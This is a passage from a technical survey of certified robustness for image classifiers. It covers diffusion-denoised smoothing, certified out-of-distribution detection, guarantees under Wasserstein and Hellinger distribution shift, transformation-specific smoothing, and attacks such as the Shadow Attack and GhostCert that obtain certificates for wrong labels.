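| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

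On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement over the pretrained classifier. SmoothAdv, which uses no denoiser, is still ahead at radii 0.25 and 0.5, with certified accuracy of 74.9 and 63.4 per cent. The claim of a new state of the art therefore holds on CIFAR-10 only for larger radii. On ImageNet, the average certified radius rose from 2.113 to 2.212 at σ = 1.

The earlier *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) is more cautious about bad copies and separates out cleaned images that no longer show the original subject, which it calls hallucinated. It treats an image as hallucinated if the classifier mislabels it. That test is unreliable at the start of fine-tuning, when the classifier also mislabels cleaned images whose subject is intact. The harder noise of Hedayatnia and colleagues could produce more hallucinated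 images, and they advise keeping the change small enough to leave the content recognisable.

The gains on ImageNet are uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, compared with 500 for CIFAR-10, and a score near 60 per cent on 100 images has a margin of error of about ten points. Randomness in training may also matter. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 inputs that a verifier could certify at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. These networks were trained in the ordinary way and were not smoothed, so the figure does not carry over to denoised classifiers, but it is a reason to want several training runs before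 trusting a gain of five points.

All of these results come from standard test images. A diffusion model trained on clear photographs may estimate the noise less accurately in fog, and the classifier would then face a shift from the denoiser as well as the shift from the fog. Hedayatnia and colleagues did not test this.

### Certified detection of unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data and reject them. A common detector uses the classifier's highest label probability as a confidence score and rejects any input that scores below a threshold. An attacker can defeat it by slightly altering an unfamiliar image to raise its score above the threshold. A certificate for such a detector is an upper bound on the score for all inputs within a given distance of the original image.

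Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, built a system of this kind called DISTRO at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. It takes an earlier system, ProoD, and puts a diffusion denoiser before the main classifier. ProoD combines this classifier with a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. If the classifier gives label y the probability h_y, and there are K labels, the combined probability is

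q · h_y + (1 − q)/K.

When q is small, every label gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier returns. Since h_y cannot exceed 1, the score is at most 1/K + q(K − 1)/K, so an upper bound on q also bounds the score, without a certificate for the main classifier. With ten labels, if interval bound propagation proves that q stays below 0.3 throughout an ℓ∞ ball, the score stays below 0.37 there.

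Franco and colleagues tested the system with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and several other datasets, including house numbers, textures and pure noise, as the unfamiliar data. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The attacker may change each pixel value of the unfamiliar image by up to 0.01.

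| System | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.6% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Network also trained on unrelated images | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0% |
| ProoD | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The true worst case for DISTRO lies between the guaranteed 59.5 per cent and the 83.2 per cent measured under attack. The denoiser improved only the result under attack, because the guarantee comes from ProoD's discriminator. Franco and colleagues point out that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so a better attack might lower the 83.2 per cent. The denoiser clearly helped on familiar images, where the share of correct predictions with any certified ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.12 rose from 33.9 per cent for ProoD to 82.8 per cent for DISTRO.

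If an operator sets the threshold so that DISTRO accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, it also accepts 5.3 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Under attack, it accepts 34.6 per cent of unfamiliar images, and the certificates do not rule out an attacker getting all of them accepted.

The paper also offers an ℓ2 certificate that works for any smoothed classifier. If the highest smoothed probability p exceeds one half, the score within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) is at most

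p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p).

The second term is the radius multiplied by √(2/π)/σ, an upper bound on the slope of a smoothed probability. This is twice the steepest possible slope, so it is looser than necessary. The theorem is correct but of little use to a detector. It does not apply when p is below one half, where a good detector should place unfamiliar images. When p is above about 0.66, the theorem's bound exceeds 1, which no probability can do anyway. The bound is informative only between these limits, where the radius is at most about 0.05 at σ = 0.12.

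More seriously, the ℓ2 figure of 89.0 per cent reported for DISTRO is not a guaranteed minimum. Franco and colleagues gave a score of 0 to every image with p of one half or less, as if no attacker could raise it, and scored familiar images by their upper bounds instead of their actual confidence. Both choices make familiar and unfamiliar images look easier to separate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates a standard bound that covers all values of p. Within radius r, the probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). For p = 0.45, r = 0.06 and σ = 0.12, the bound allows a rise to 0.65, well above the assumed 0.

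Some of the ℓ∞ figures also need checking. In a second comparison with networks of equal size, the older detector ATOM has a guaranteed AUC of 97.6 per cent but an AUC of 62.8 per cent under attack. A guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the AUC under an actual attack at the same budget, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Even a correct bound does not show that a detector will catch an unfamiliar image, because the system accepts the image if its score is already high before any attack. The bound also does not protect familiar images from forced rejection. An attacker could lower their scores, and ruling that out would take a lower bound on those scores. The unfamiliar test images mostly showed other subjects or no subject at all, so the results do not show whether DISTRO would reject a foggy photograph of a familiar subject.

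*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* has a different target, familiar inputs that an attacker has altered. If a change of length ‖δ‖ flips the label of x, the new label's margin is at most

c · L · ‖δ‖ − (margin at x),

where c is a constant that depends on the norm. A successful attack on an image with a large margin therefore leaves a small one, which the detector can flag. The inequality gives no such limit for an image of an unknown subject, because it has no clean counterpart with a correct label.

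### Pretrained models and changes described in words

Recent certification work on large pretrained models has mostly used standard test images. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies CLIP and EVA-CLIP, which map images and captions into a shared feature space, and reports average certified radii of 0.82 and 0.91 on ImageNet. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that generate text by having a second model sort their answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. Its certificates cover attacks on the input. Neither paper shows how much certified accuracy a pretrained model keeps in fog or on a new domain.

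Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify a vision-language model against a change that the user describes in words. The model gives an image the label whose description has features most similar to the image's. The user describes the change with two captions, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", whose features span a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's features that lies in this plane towards the second caption and keeps the rest fixed. Along this path, each label's score is a constant plus a sine wave in the angle of rotation, so the certifier can calculate exactly where one label overtakes another.

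In one example, the label stays "gyoza" until 77 per cent of the way to the triangular version, then becomes "samosa". For a softer-looking photograph, it changes to "dumplings" at 63 per cent, which is arguably correct, since gyoza are dumplings. Moving the food onto a plate does not change the label.

The calculation is exact for the path through the model's features, but it does not prove that real photographs of triangular gyoza have features on that path. Yang and colleagues support that assumption with tests on generated and real images, in which the predicted label changes matched the model's behaviour. Anyone who applies the certificate to real photographs is therefore relying partly on those tests.

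## Guarantees that cover distribution shift directly

Some researchers certify a model's accuracy under distribution shift, because certificates for single inputs and certified accuracy scores do not show how accurate the model will be once its data change. They prove that a model that is right on, say, 90 per cent of inputs from the original distribution is right on at least some lower share of inputs from every distribution within a stated distance of the original. Like a test score, this guarantee does not identify which inputs the model gets right.

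### Accuracy under a Wasserstein shift

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one into the other. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use it to certify a system that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image once and returns the base classifier's label for that noisy copy. The system doesn't take a vote over many noisy copies, so a prediction takes no more computation than usual, but the same image can get different labels on different runs.

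Take two images with the same true label at an ℓ2 distance d. Their noisy copies form two Gaussian clouds whose centres are d apart. The plane halfway between the centres separates the region where the first cloud is denser from the region where the second is. The first cloud has a share Φ(d/2σ) of its copies on its own side, and the second has a share 1 − Φ(d/2σ) there. No other region separates the clouds better, so the probability of any event, including "the classifier is right", differs between the two images by at most

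ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1.

Now match the original distribution with the shifted one so that the average distance between partners is at most ε. The difference in accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over all pairs. Because the curve of ψ flattens as d grows, the average of ψ(d) is never more than ψ of the average distance (Jensen's inequality). Hence

accuracy on the shifted data ≥ accuracy on the original data − (2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1).

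With an original accuracy of 90 per cent and ε = σ/2, the penalty is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 20 points, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 70 per cent. It falls to 52 per cent at ε = σ and 22 per cent at ε = 2σ, and reaches zero at about ε = 3.3σ. The 90 per cent has to be the accuracy of the noisy system, so raising σ reduces the penalty but usually also lowers the original accuracy.

The proof pairs inputs from before and after the shift only if they have the same true label, so the distance is finite only if every class is as common after the shift as before. If cats make up a larger share of inputs in deployment than in the test set, the distance is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

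Kumar and colleagues estimate accuracy on the original distribution from 100,000 samples, with 99.9 per cent confidence, in about 25 seconds. Ordinary smoothing needs roughly as many samples to certify a single image.

The bound also covers adversarial attacks, because the attacker's altered images form a shifted distribution. Here ε limits the average change, not the change to each image, so the attacker can leave resistant images alone and change vulnerable ones by more than ε. When Kumar and colleagues simulated such an attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy fell far below what they could certify for the noisy system.

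The same inequality can be applied in reverse, to bound accuracy on clean images when someone has altered a data set to make it useless for training. A buyer can compute this lower bound from accuracy on the altered validation images, provided the supplier changed the images by no more than ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy was similar on altered and clean images, but both were substantially lower than with ordinary training.

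### Noise in brightness, hue and colour

Brightening every CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, is a Wasserstein shift of about 5.5, the distance that each image moves. No other matching of original to brightened images gives a smaller distance, because the average image moves that far too. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25 and an original accuracy of 90 per cent, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero at a shift of only ε = 0.82. Lowering the guaranteed bound on the accuracy loss to 20 points for the brightness shift would require a σ of about 11, which would make any image unrecognizable.

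The remedy is to randomise the property expected to shift. Suppose the system draws a single Gaussian random number with σ = 0.5 and adds it to every pixel value. If no values are clipped, brightening by 0.1 now counts as a distance of 0.1 instead of 5.5, and the penalty is 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or 8 points. The noise leaves shapes intact, so a network can learn to handle it.

The proof carries over to any transformation whose parameters add up, meaning that applying it with θ₁ and then with θ₂ gives the same image as applying it once with θ₁ + θ₂. Kumar and colleagues use three:

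- A colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2 to the power of three separate parameters, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of length √2, which costs at most 5.6 points with Gaussian noise of σ = 10 on the parameters.
- A hue shift turns the hue of every pixel by the same angle around the colour circle.
- A brightness and saturation shift adds a multiple of the image's average brightness, and of its average saturation, to every pixel and then rescales. With noise drawn uniformly between 0 and a for each of the two parameters, the penalty is ε/a. At a = 12, adding the average brightness once costs at most 8.3 points.

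For hue shifts, the noise is a random angle from the whole circle. Every hue-shifted version of an image then has exactly the same distribution of noisy copies, so the penalty is zero. The best CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 87.9 per cent for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues get the same effect by picking one of the three channels at random, rescaling it and setting the other two to zero. The certified accuracy was 87.1 per cent, again for shifts of any size.

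These guarantees come from discarding the information that the shift would corrupt. Animals and vehicles are recognisable in a single channel, but a classifier that must tell red traffic lights from green ones could not use this method. The Gaussian version is more similar than it looks, because it scales each channel by a power of two, and noise of σ = 10 in the exponent usually leaves one channel hundreds of times brighter than the next.

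A certificate also covers only changes that follow its exact formula. Adding 0.1 to the red, green and blue values of every pixel changes the saturation of pale and dark pixels by different amounts. No setting of the brightness and saturation parameters reproduces this, so the plain brightening from the start is infinitely far away under that certificate. The published version, *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), adds results for photographs of house numbers, which show the same trends as CIFAR-10.

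### Accuracy under a Hellinger shift

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a distance that depends on how often each input occurs and ignores how far apart inputs are. If an input z, together with its label, has probability p(z) before the shift and q(z) after it, the Hellinger distance H satisfies

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)·q(z)).

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no input in common. The square roots of the probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the sum is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. The proof works with these angles. For a classifier's error rate, the resulting formula simplifies to

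error after the shift ≤ sin²(A + B),

where sin²A is the original error rate, cos B = 1 − ρ², and ρ is the largest Hellinger distance to be covered. It holds as long as A + B is at most 90 degrees. With an original error rate of 10 per cent, A is 18.4 degrees. A shift of ρ = 0.1 adds 8.1 degrees and raises the bound to 20 per cent. At ρ = 0.2 the bound is 32 per cent, and at ρ = 0.5 it is 75 per cent.

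The method needs only a labelled sample from the original distribution and a loss with a known maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It doesn't require noise, a Lipschitz constant or access to the network. Sampling error adds a little to the bound. With 10,000 labelled examples and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance for the original error rate alone is about 1.6 percentage points. Weber and colleagues computed certificates for large networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models that classify reviews and sentence pairs. They describe their ImageNet results as the first non-trivial ones for that data set.

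No formula that uses only the error rate and ρ can give a tighter bound, because a distribution that makes the misclassified inputs more common, and changes nothing else, reaches the bound exactly. Most real shifts raise the error rate by less than the bound allows. Suppose two classes are equally common and the classifier mislabels 20 per cent of the first and none of the second. If the first class grows from 50 to 64 per cent of inputs, the Hellinger distance is 0.1 and the error rate rises from 10 to 12.8 per cent, while the bound allows 20. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies. All the measured errors were within the bounds, and most were far from them.

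The bound was much closer on coloured digits, where colour gives the right class for every original image and the wrong class for every image in the test domain. If one digit in ten has the flipped colour, the Hellinger distance is 0.23. For a classifier with no errors on the original images, the formula then allows an error rate of up to 10 per cent, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that relies only on colour.

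Kumar and colleagues object that the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum whenever two distributions have no inputs in common, however similar the images are. This can happen when every photograph is brightened slightly. The Wasserstein distance handles that case better, but it gives a loose bound when a few inputs change a lot. If a classifier has 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a random tenth of the images become brighter by 0.1, accuracy cannot fall by more than 10 points, because the other images are unchanged. The Hellinger bound allows a loss of 26 points. The Wasserstein bound with pixel noise of σ = 0.25 allows a loss of 73 points, because it uses only the average distance of 0.55 and must also hold when an attacker spreads that distance over many images.

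### Certificates for named transformations

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, returns to certificates for individual images, but measures the change by the setting of a known transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of by pixel distance. Each certificate covers every setting within a range. The share of test images that are both classified correctly and certified is therefore a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of settings in that range, on images otherwise like those in the test set.

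The method is simplest when two applications of a transformation amount to one application with a different setting. Gaussian blur is an example, because blurring with squared radius α and then with β is the same as blurring once with α + β. The smoothed classifier blurs the image by random amounts and takes a vote. Since blur can only be positive, the random amounts need not come from a Gaussian. With an exponential distribution of mean m, an argument like the one for Gaussian noise certifies every squared radius below

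m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))),

where p_A is the leading label's share of the vote. At p_A = 0.9 this is 1.61m. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give 1.28m. Brightness, contrast and translation also combine in this way.

Rotation does not, because of interpolation: turning an image by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it once by 30. TSS handles the interpolation error in these steps:

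1. Rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles across the range.
2. Certify each rotated image with ordinary pixel noise, which gives an ℓ2 radius for each. Let R be the smallest.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest image in the series.
4. Issue the certificate if all the rotated images have the same label as the original and M is smaller than R.

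Every possible rotated image then lies inside one of the certified balls. The third step is the difficult one because there are infinitely many angles between any two in the series. TSS measures the distances at a second, much finer set of angles and adds an allowance for the angles in between, based on a proven limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. Measuring a distance does not require running the network, so the fine set adds little computation. On CIFAR-10, with 556 angles in the series and 200 finer steps in each gap, this takes less than two seconds per image.

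The table compares certified robust accuracy with accuracy under attacks that search the same range of settings. The last column is for an ordinary network, which correctly labels 74.4 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images and 88.6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

| Transformation and range | Data | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
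| Brightness, ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | ImageNet | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation, ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | ImageNet | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

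For brightness, the certificate is nearly tight and the system is far better than an ordinary network. For rotation, the 30.4 per cent was the first substantial guarantee on the full ImageNet data set against every angle in the range. In the same comparison, the distributional method of Fischer and colleagues reached 16 per cent, and only against randomly chosen angles. Their 73 per cent was for a restricted version of ImageNet. Under attack, however, the ordinary network did almost as well as TSS for rotation and better for scaling. An attacker who controls only one number can try nearly all its values, so those results are probably close to the true worst case. For these two transformations, TSS would therefore give an operator a proof but few or no extra correct answers. Each figure comes from 500 images.

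Some of these certificates cannot guarantee individual predictions in use, because such a guarantee requires that one of the permitted changes undo the attacker's. Darkening undoes brightening if no pixel values were clipped, but further blurring cannot sharpen an image, and software rotation is not exactly reversible. For blur and rotation, the operator therefore has only a score for the test set.

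Software rotation also differs from tilting a camera. TSS sets everything outside a central circle to black and interpolates in one particular way, whereas a tilted camera records new pixels. To allow for such differences, Li, Rimanic and colleagues certified rotation together with a brightness change of up to 20 per cent and any further change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05. Certified accuracy on ImageNet under these combined changes was 26.6 per cent.

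### Recent extensions

Work since 2025 mostly extends the Wasserstein approach to other models and other kinds of prediction. Kumar and colleagues avoided Lipschitz constants because these are extremely large for ordinary deep networks, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses them to bound the expected loss after a shift. The bound is the original loss plus a penalty that grows with the shift's Wasserstein radius and with a certified limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz, such as LipNeXt, keep this limit small, so the approach is more practical than it was in 2022. The bound assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, an assumption the coloured digits violate if the input is only the colour.

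*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) trains a network against the worst distribution near the training data and proves a bound on the loss for attacked test data. The probability that the bound fails shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples. Protection against an attack budget of ε at test time typically requires training with a larger budget. The paper also extends the result to general shifts between domains.

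Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that a model's errors on new cases will stay below with a stated probability. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that if the shift moves every value by at most η, raising the threshold by η preserves this guarantee. A system that reports ranges would then have to report wider ones, even when nothing has shifted. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies a Wasserstein ball to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, so the ball contains distributions of tasks rather than distributions of images.

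### The size of the shift in practice

All these bounds require a number for the size of the shift. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues either drew the alterations from a distribution whose average size they could calculate, or measured the average change on a sample and added a margin for sampling error. Both methods require the original of each altered image, but an operator has only the altered images.

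In principle, a Wasserstein distance can be estimated without such pairs by bounding how far each of the two samples is from the distribution it was drawn from. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), which applies Wasserstein bounds to audits of fairness between groups, gives a bound of this kind. With many dimensions, the bound shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so halving the bound could take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. With three colour parameters, it would take about eight times as many, but the operator would first have to work out each image's parameters.

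Estimating the Hellinger distance from data is no easier, and Weber and colleagues call it largely an open problem. The exception is a shift that changes only the class frequencies, because the distance then depends only on those frequencies. But an operator who knows the new frequencies, and is sure that nothing else has changed, can calculate the new accuracy directly by weighting the error rate for each class by its new frequency.

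TSS needs only the largest setting that will occur, which an engineer may know without data. For example, a camera's mounting may limit its tilt, or its exposure control may limit changes in brightness. This is the most realistic use of the three methods, provided the formula matches what the camera does.

None of the three guarantees covers fog. No setting of the colour, hue or brightness parameters turns a clear photograph into a foggy one, foggy images rarely occur in a clear test set, and TSS has no fog transformation. Li, Rimanic and colleagues report that their models also resisted the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C in tests, but they do not certify this resistance. Kumar and colleagues name weather as a problem for future work.

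An operator who can label 500 images from the new conditions can measure accuracy there to within about four percentage points, without assuming anything about the kind or size of the shift. The bounds are useful mainly before deployment, or when labels arrive too late to help.

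## Certificates on wrong predictions and the dispute over their security value

A classifier that labels every image "cat" never changes its answer, so a certifier could correctly certify an unlimited radius at every input. On CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten shows a cat, nine in ten of those certificates would be for wrong predictions. Cullen and colleagues use a constant classifier as an example in their 2025 position paper, which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

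This classifier is easy to spot from the usual test score, certified robust accuracy, which is 10 per cent at every ε. But a user who receives a single prediction sees only that prediction and its certificate, and a ship labelled "cat" gets the strongest certificate possible.

Less absurd classifiers also make stable mistakes. Mangal and colleagues describe a model that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, which often appears with dogs in the training data. They argue that a model can rely on sensible features only if it is robust, since a label that changes with meaningless pixel noise must depend on something no person would consider relevant. Robustness is not enough, though, because a network that relied on the tennis ball could be as stable in its mistakes as the smoothed classifier that sorted digits by colour.

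### The Shadow Attack

An attacker can also create such mistakes deliberately. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced the Shadow Attack in *Breaking certified defenses*. It makes a certified classifier mislabel an image and issue a large certificate for the wrong label, which they call a spoofed certificate. An ordinary attack tends to stop just across the decision boundary, where the certified radius is close to zero. The Shadow Attack moves further into the wrong label's region, until the altered image is far from the boundary in every direction.

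This requires a large change in ℓ2 distance, but the image can still look natural. The attack penalises changes that vary abruptly between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour balance, or affect red, green and blue differently. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of parts of the picture. Against randomized smoothing, the attack uses many noisy copies of the image at once, so that most of them receive the same wrong label.

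Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. On validation images where the classifier did not abstain, the attack always succeeded when it could change the three colour channels separately, and succeeded on 98.5 per cent when it had to change them equally. The table gives average certified radii.

| Data | σ | Unmodified images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
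| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average than natural ones, which is true on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the altered images' radii are almost equal to those of natural images at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. The attack normally tries every wrong label and keeps the best result, but on ImageNet it tried only ten labels to save computation, which may partly explain the smaller radii.

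On CIFAR-10, trusting predictions more when they had a larger radius would have been worse than ignoring the radius. At σ = 0.12, the altered images had radii tightly clustered around 0.22, well above the average for genuine images. Training with SmoothAdv raised the average radius of genuine images at σ = 0.5 to 0.60, but altered images still averaged 0.65.

The attack also worked on networks trained and certified with CROWN-IBP. For eight large CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, an average of 50.2 per cent of altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, while 46.1 per cent of unmodified images received a correct label with one. At 8/255 the figures were 32.7 and 28.8 per cent. (In the text of the paper, the attack rate at 2/255 is only about 15 per cent, which disagrees with these detailed results.)

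All these certificates can be true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the clean image lies outside the ball around the altered one. Their truth also sets a minimum size for the change. Let R be the certified radius of the correct label at the clean image x, and r the certified radius of the wrong label at the altered image x′. As with the low-contrast images, the two balls cannot overlap, so

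‖x′ − x‖ ≥ R + r.

An attacker must therefore move a correctly labelled image by more than ε to get a wrong label past a run-time check at ε. If the clean image also had a certificate at ε, the attacker must move it by at least 2ε.

### GhostCert

A more recent attack, GhostCert, needs much smaller changes than the Shadow Attack (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026, *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*). It changes only the regions of the image that matter most to the classifier's decision. These regions follow the outlines of objects, so the edges of the change line up with edges already in the picture.

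In one of their examples, the clean image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed it by an ℓ2 distance of 13.28 and obtained a radius of 1.14 for the wrong label. GhostCert changed it by 4 and obtained 1.23. By the inequality above, a radius of 1.23 for the wrong label requires a change of at least 1.63, so GhostCert's change was about 2.5 times the minimum. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, GhostCert's change would alter each value by less than three brightness levels, but the attack concentrates it in part of the image.

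Vo and colleagues tested three defences on ImageNet:

- a single smoothed network;
- a smoothed ensemble of three networks, of the kind that Horváth and colleagues proposed;
- DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large transformer and smooths the combination.

For each defence and noise level, they chose 100 images that the defence had classified correctly with a certificate. The attacker knew the whole model, including σ, and could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of 2 to 10.

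Against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced a wrong label for nearly 100 per cent of images, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40 per cent. When the attacker needed a certificate for one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80 per cent of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20 per cent. Success at this harder task fell at higher noise levels. Against DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the size of the change, and the Shadow Attack on 30 to 65 per cent.

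The highest of these rates are for attacks in which any wrong label would do. Vo and colleagues counted every misclassification in those attacks as a success, whatever its radius, so the rates do not measure how often GhostCert obtained a large certificate. On the single network, the spoofed radii were close to those of the clean images or larger. On the ensemble at σ = 1.0, they were smaller than the clean images' radii, and on DensePure they were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Some attempts to produce a particular label failed but still caused a forced rejection. On the single network at σ = 0.5, with a change of length 2, this happened in 84 per cent of the failed attempts.

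The evidence that GhostCert's changes are imperceptible is weaker. In an online study, Vo and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one altered by GhostCert and the other by the Shadow Attack. People chose GhostCert's image as the more natural one 74 per cent of the time for the smallest changes and 58 to 69 per cent for larger ones. Since both images in each pair were altered, the study does not show whether people would notice GhostCert's changes.

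Vo and colleagues state that their attack does not invalidate the certificates, but they advise caution in using a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. They found DensePure to be the most effective of the three defences.

### Attacks guided by published radii

A certificate can also help an attacker who only wants to cause a wrong label with as small a change as possible. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses the certified radius in two ways. While the label is still correct, the radius shows how far the attacker can step without missing a successful change. Once the label is wrong, the radius at that point shows how far the attacker can move back towards the clean image and keep the wrong label.

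If inputs lie on a line with the decision boundary at 0, a clean input at 1.5 has a certified radius of 1.5, so the attacker knows to step farther than that. If the step ends at −0.8, the radius there is 0.8, and the attacker can step back by slightly less than 0.8 and stay across the boundary. The total change to the input is then barely more than 1.5, the minimum needed to change the prediction. In a real network, the radii are only lower bounds on the distance to the boundary and the best direction is unknown, so the attack repeats these steps.

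The table compares this guided attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, on smoothed classifiers. The last column shows how often the guided attack made the smallest change of any attack tested, among the images it could attack.

| Data | σ | Success, guided | Success, PGD | Median change, guided | Median change, PGD | Guided change smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 73% |
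| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 84% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 63% |

According to the abstract, the attack found the smallest change 74 per cent more often than comparable attacks, and its median change was more than 10 per cent smaller. (For the last row, the paper's text gives 54 per cent instead of 63.) The attack was also faster, taking 0.53 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, compared with 2.17 for PGD.

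The success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are similar, so the comparison there is reasonably fair. The much larger gain on ImageNet is doubtful because the medians include only successful attacks, and the guided attack failed far more often than PGD there. If it failed mostly on images that need a large change, its median would be low for that reason alone.

The guided attack does not break the certificates either. On CIFAR-10, the typical successful change was 56 per cent larger than the clean image's certified radius. The attack also produced smaller changes than PGD on an MNIST network certified with interval bound propagation, though this test covered fewer settings.

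As a defence, Cullen and colleagues recommend releasing only the predicted label and keeping the radius and label probabilities confidential. Hiding the radius alone would achieve little, because anyone who knows the probabilities and σ can calculate it. Even an attacker who overestimated σ by 50% could sometimes find smaller changes to the input than with other methods.

Keeping certificates secret helps only against attackers who do not have the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the certifier, and Cullen and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could train a substitute model. A system that abstains when the certified radius is below a fixed threshold also gives away some information, because each abstention shows that the radius is below that threshold.

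### Whether a certificate rules out an attack

Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system with a run-time check returns a label, the input "is not an adversarial example". Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked. Both theorems are correct, and they do not conflict because they make different assumptions about the attacker.

Suppose the system on the line checks at ε = 1 and receives the input 1.2, which it labels "positive" with a certificate. The input could be genuine, or an attacker could have moved it there from 2.0 (a change of 0.8) or from −0.5 (a change of 1.7). The certificate is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the input received.

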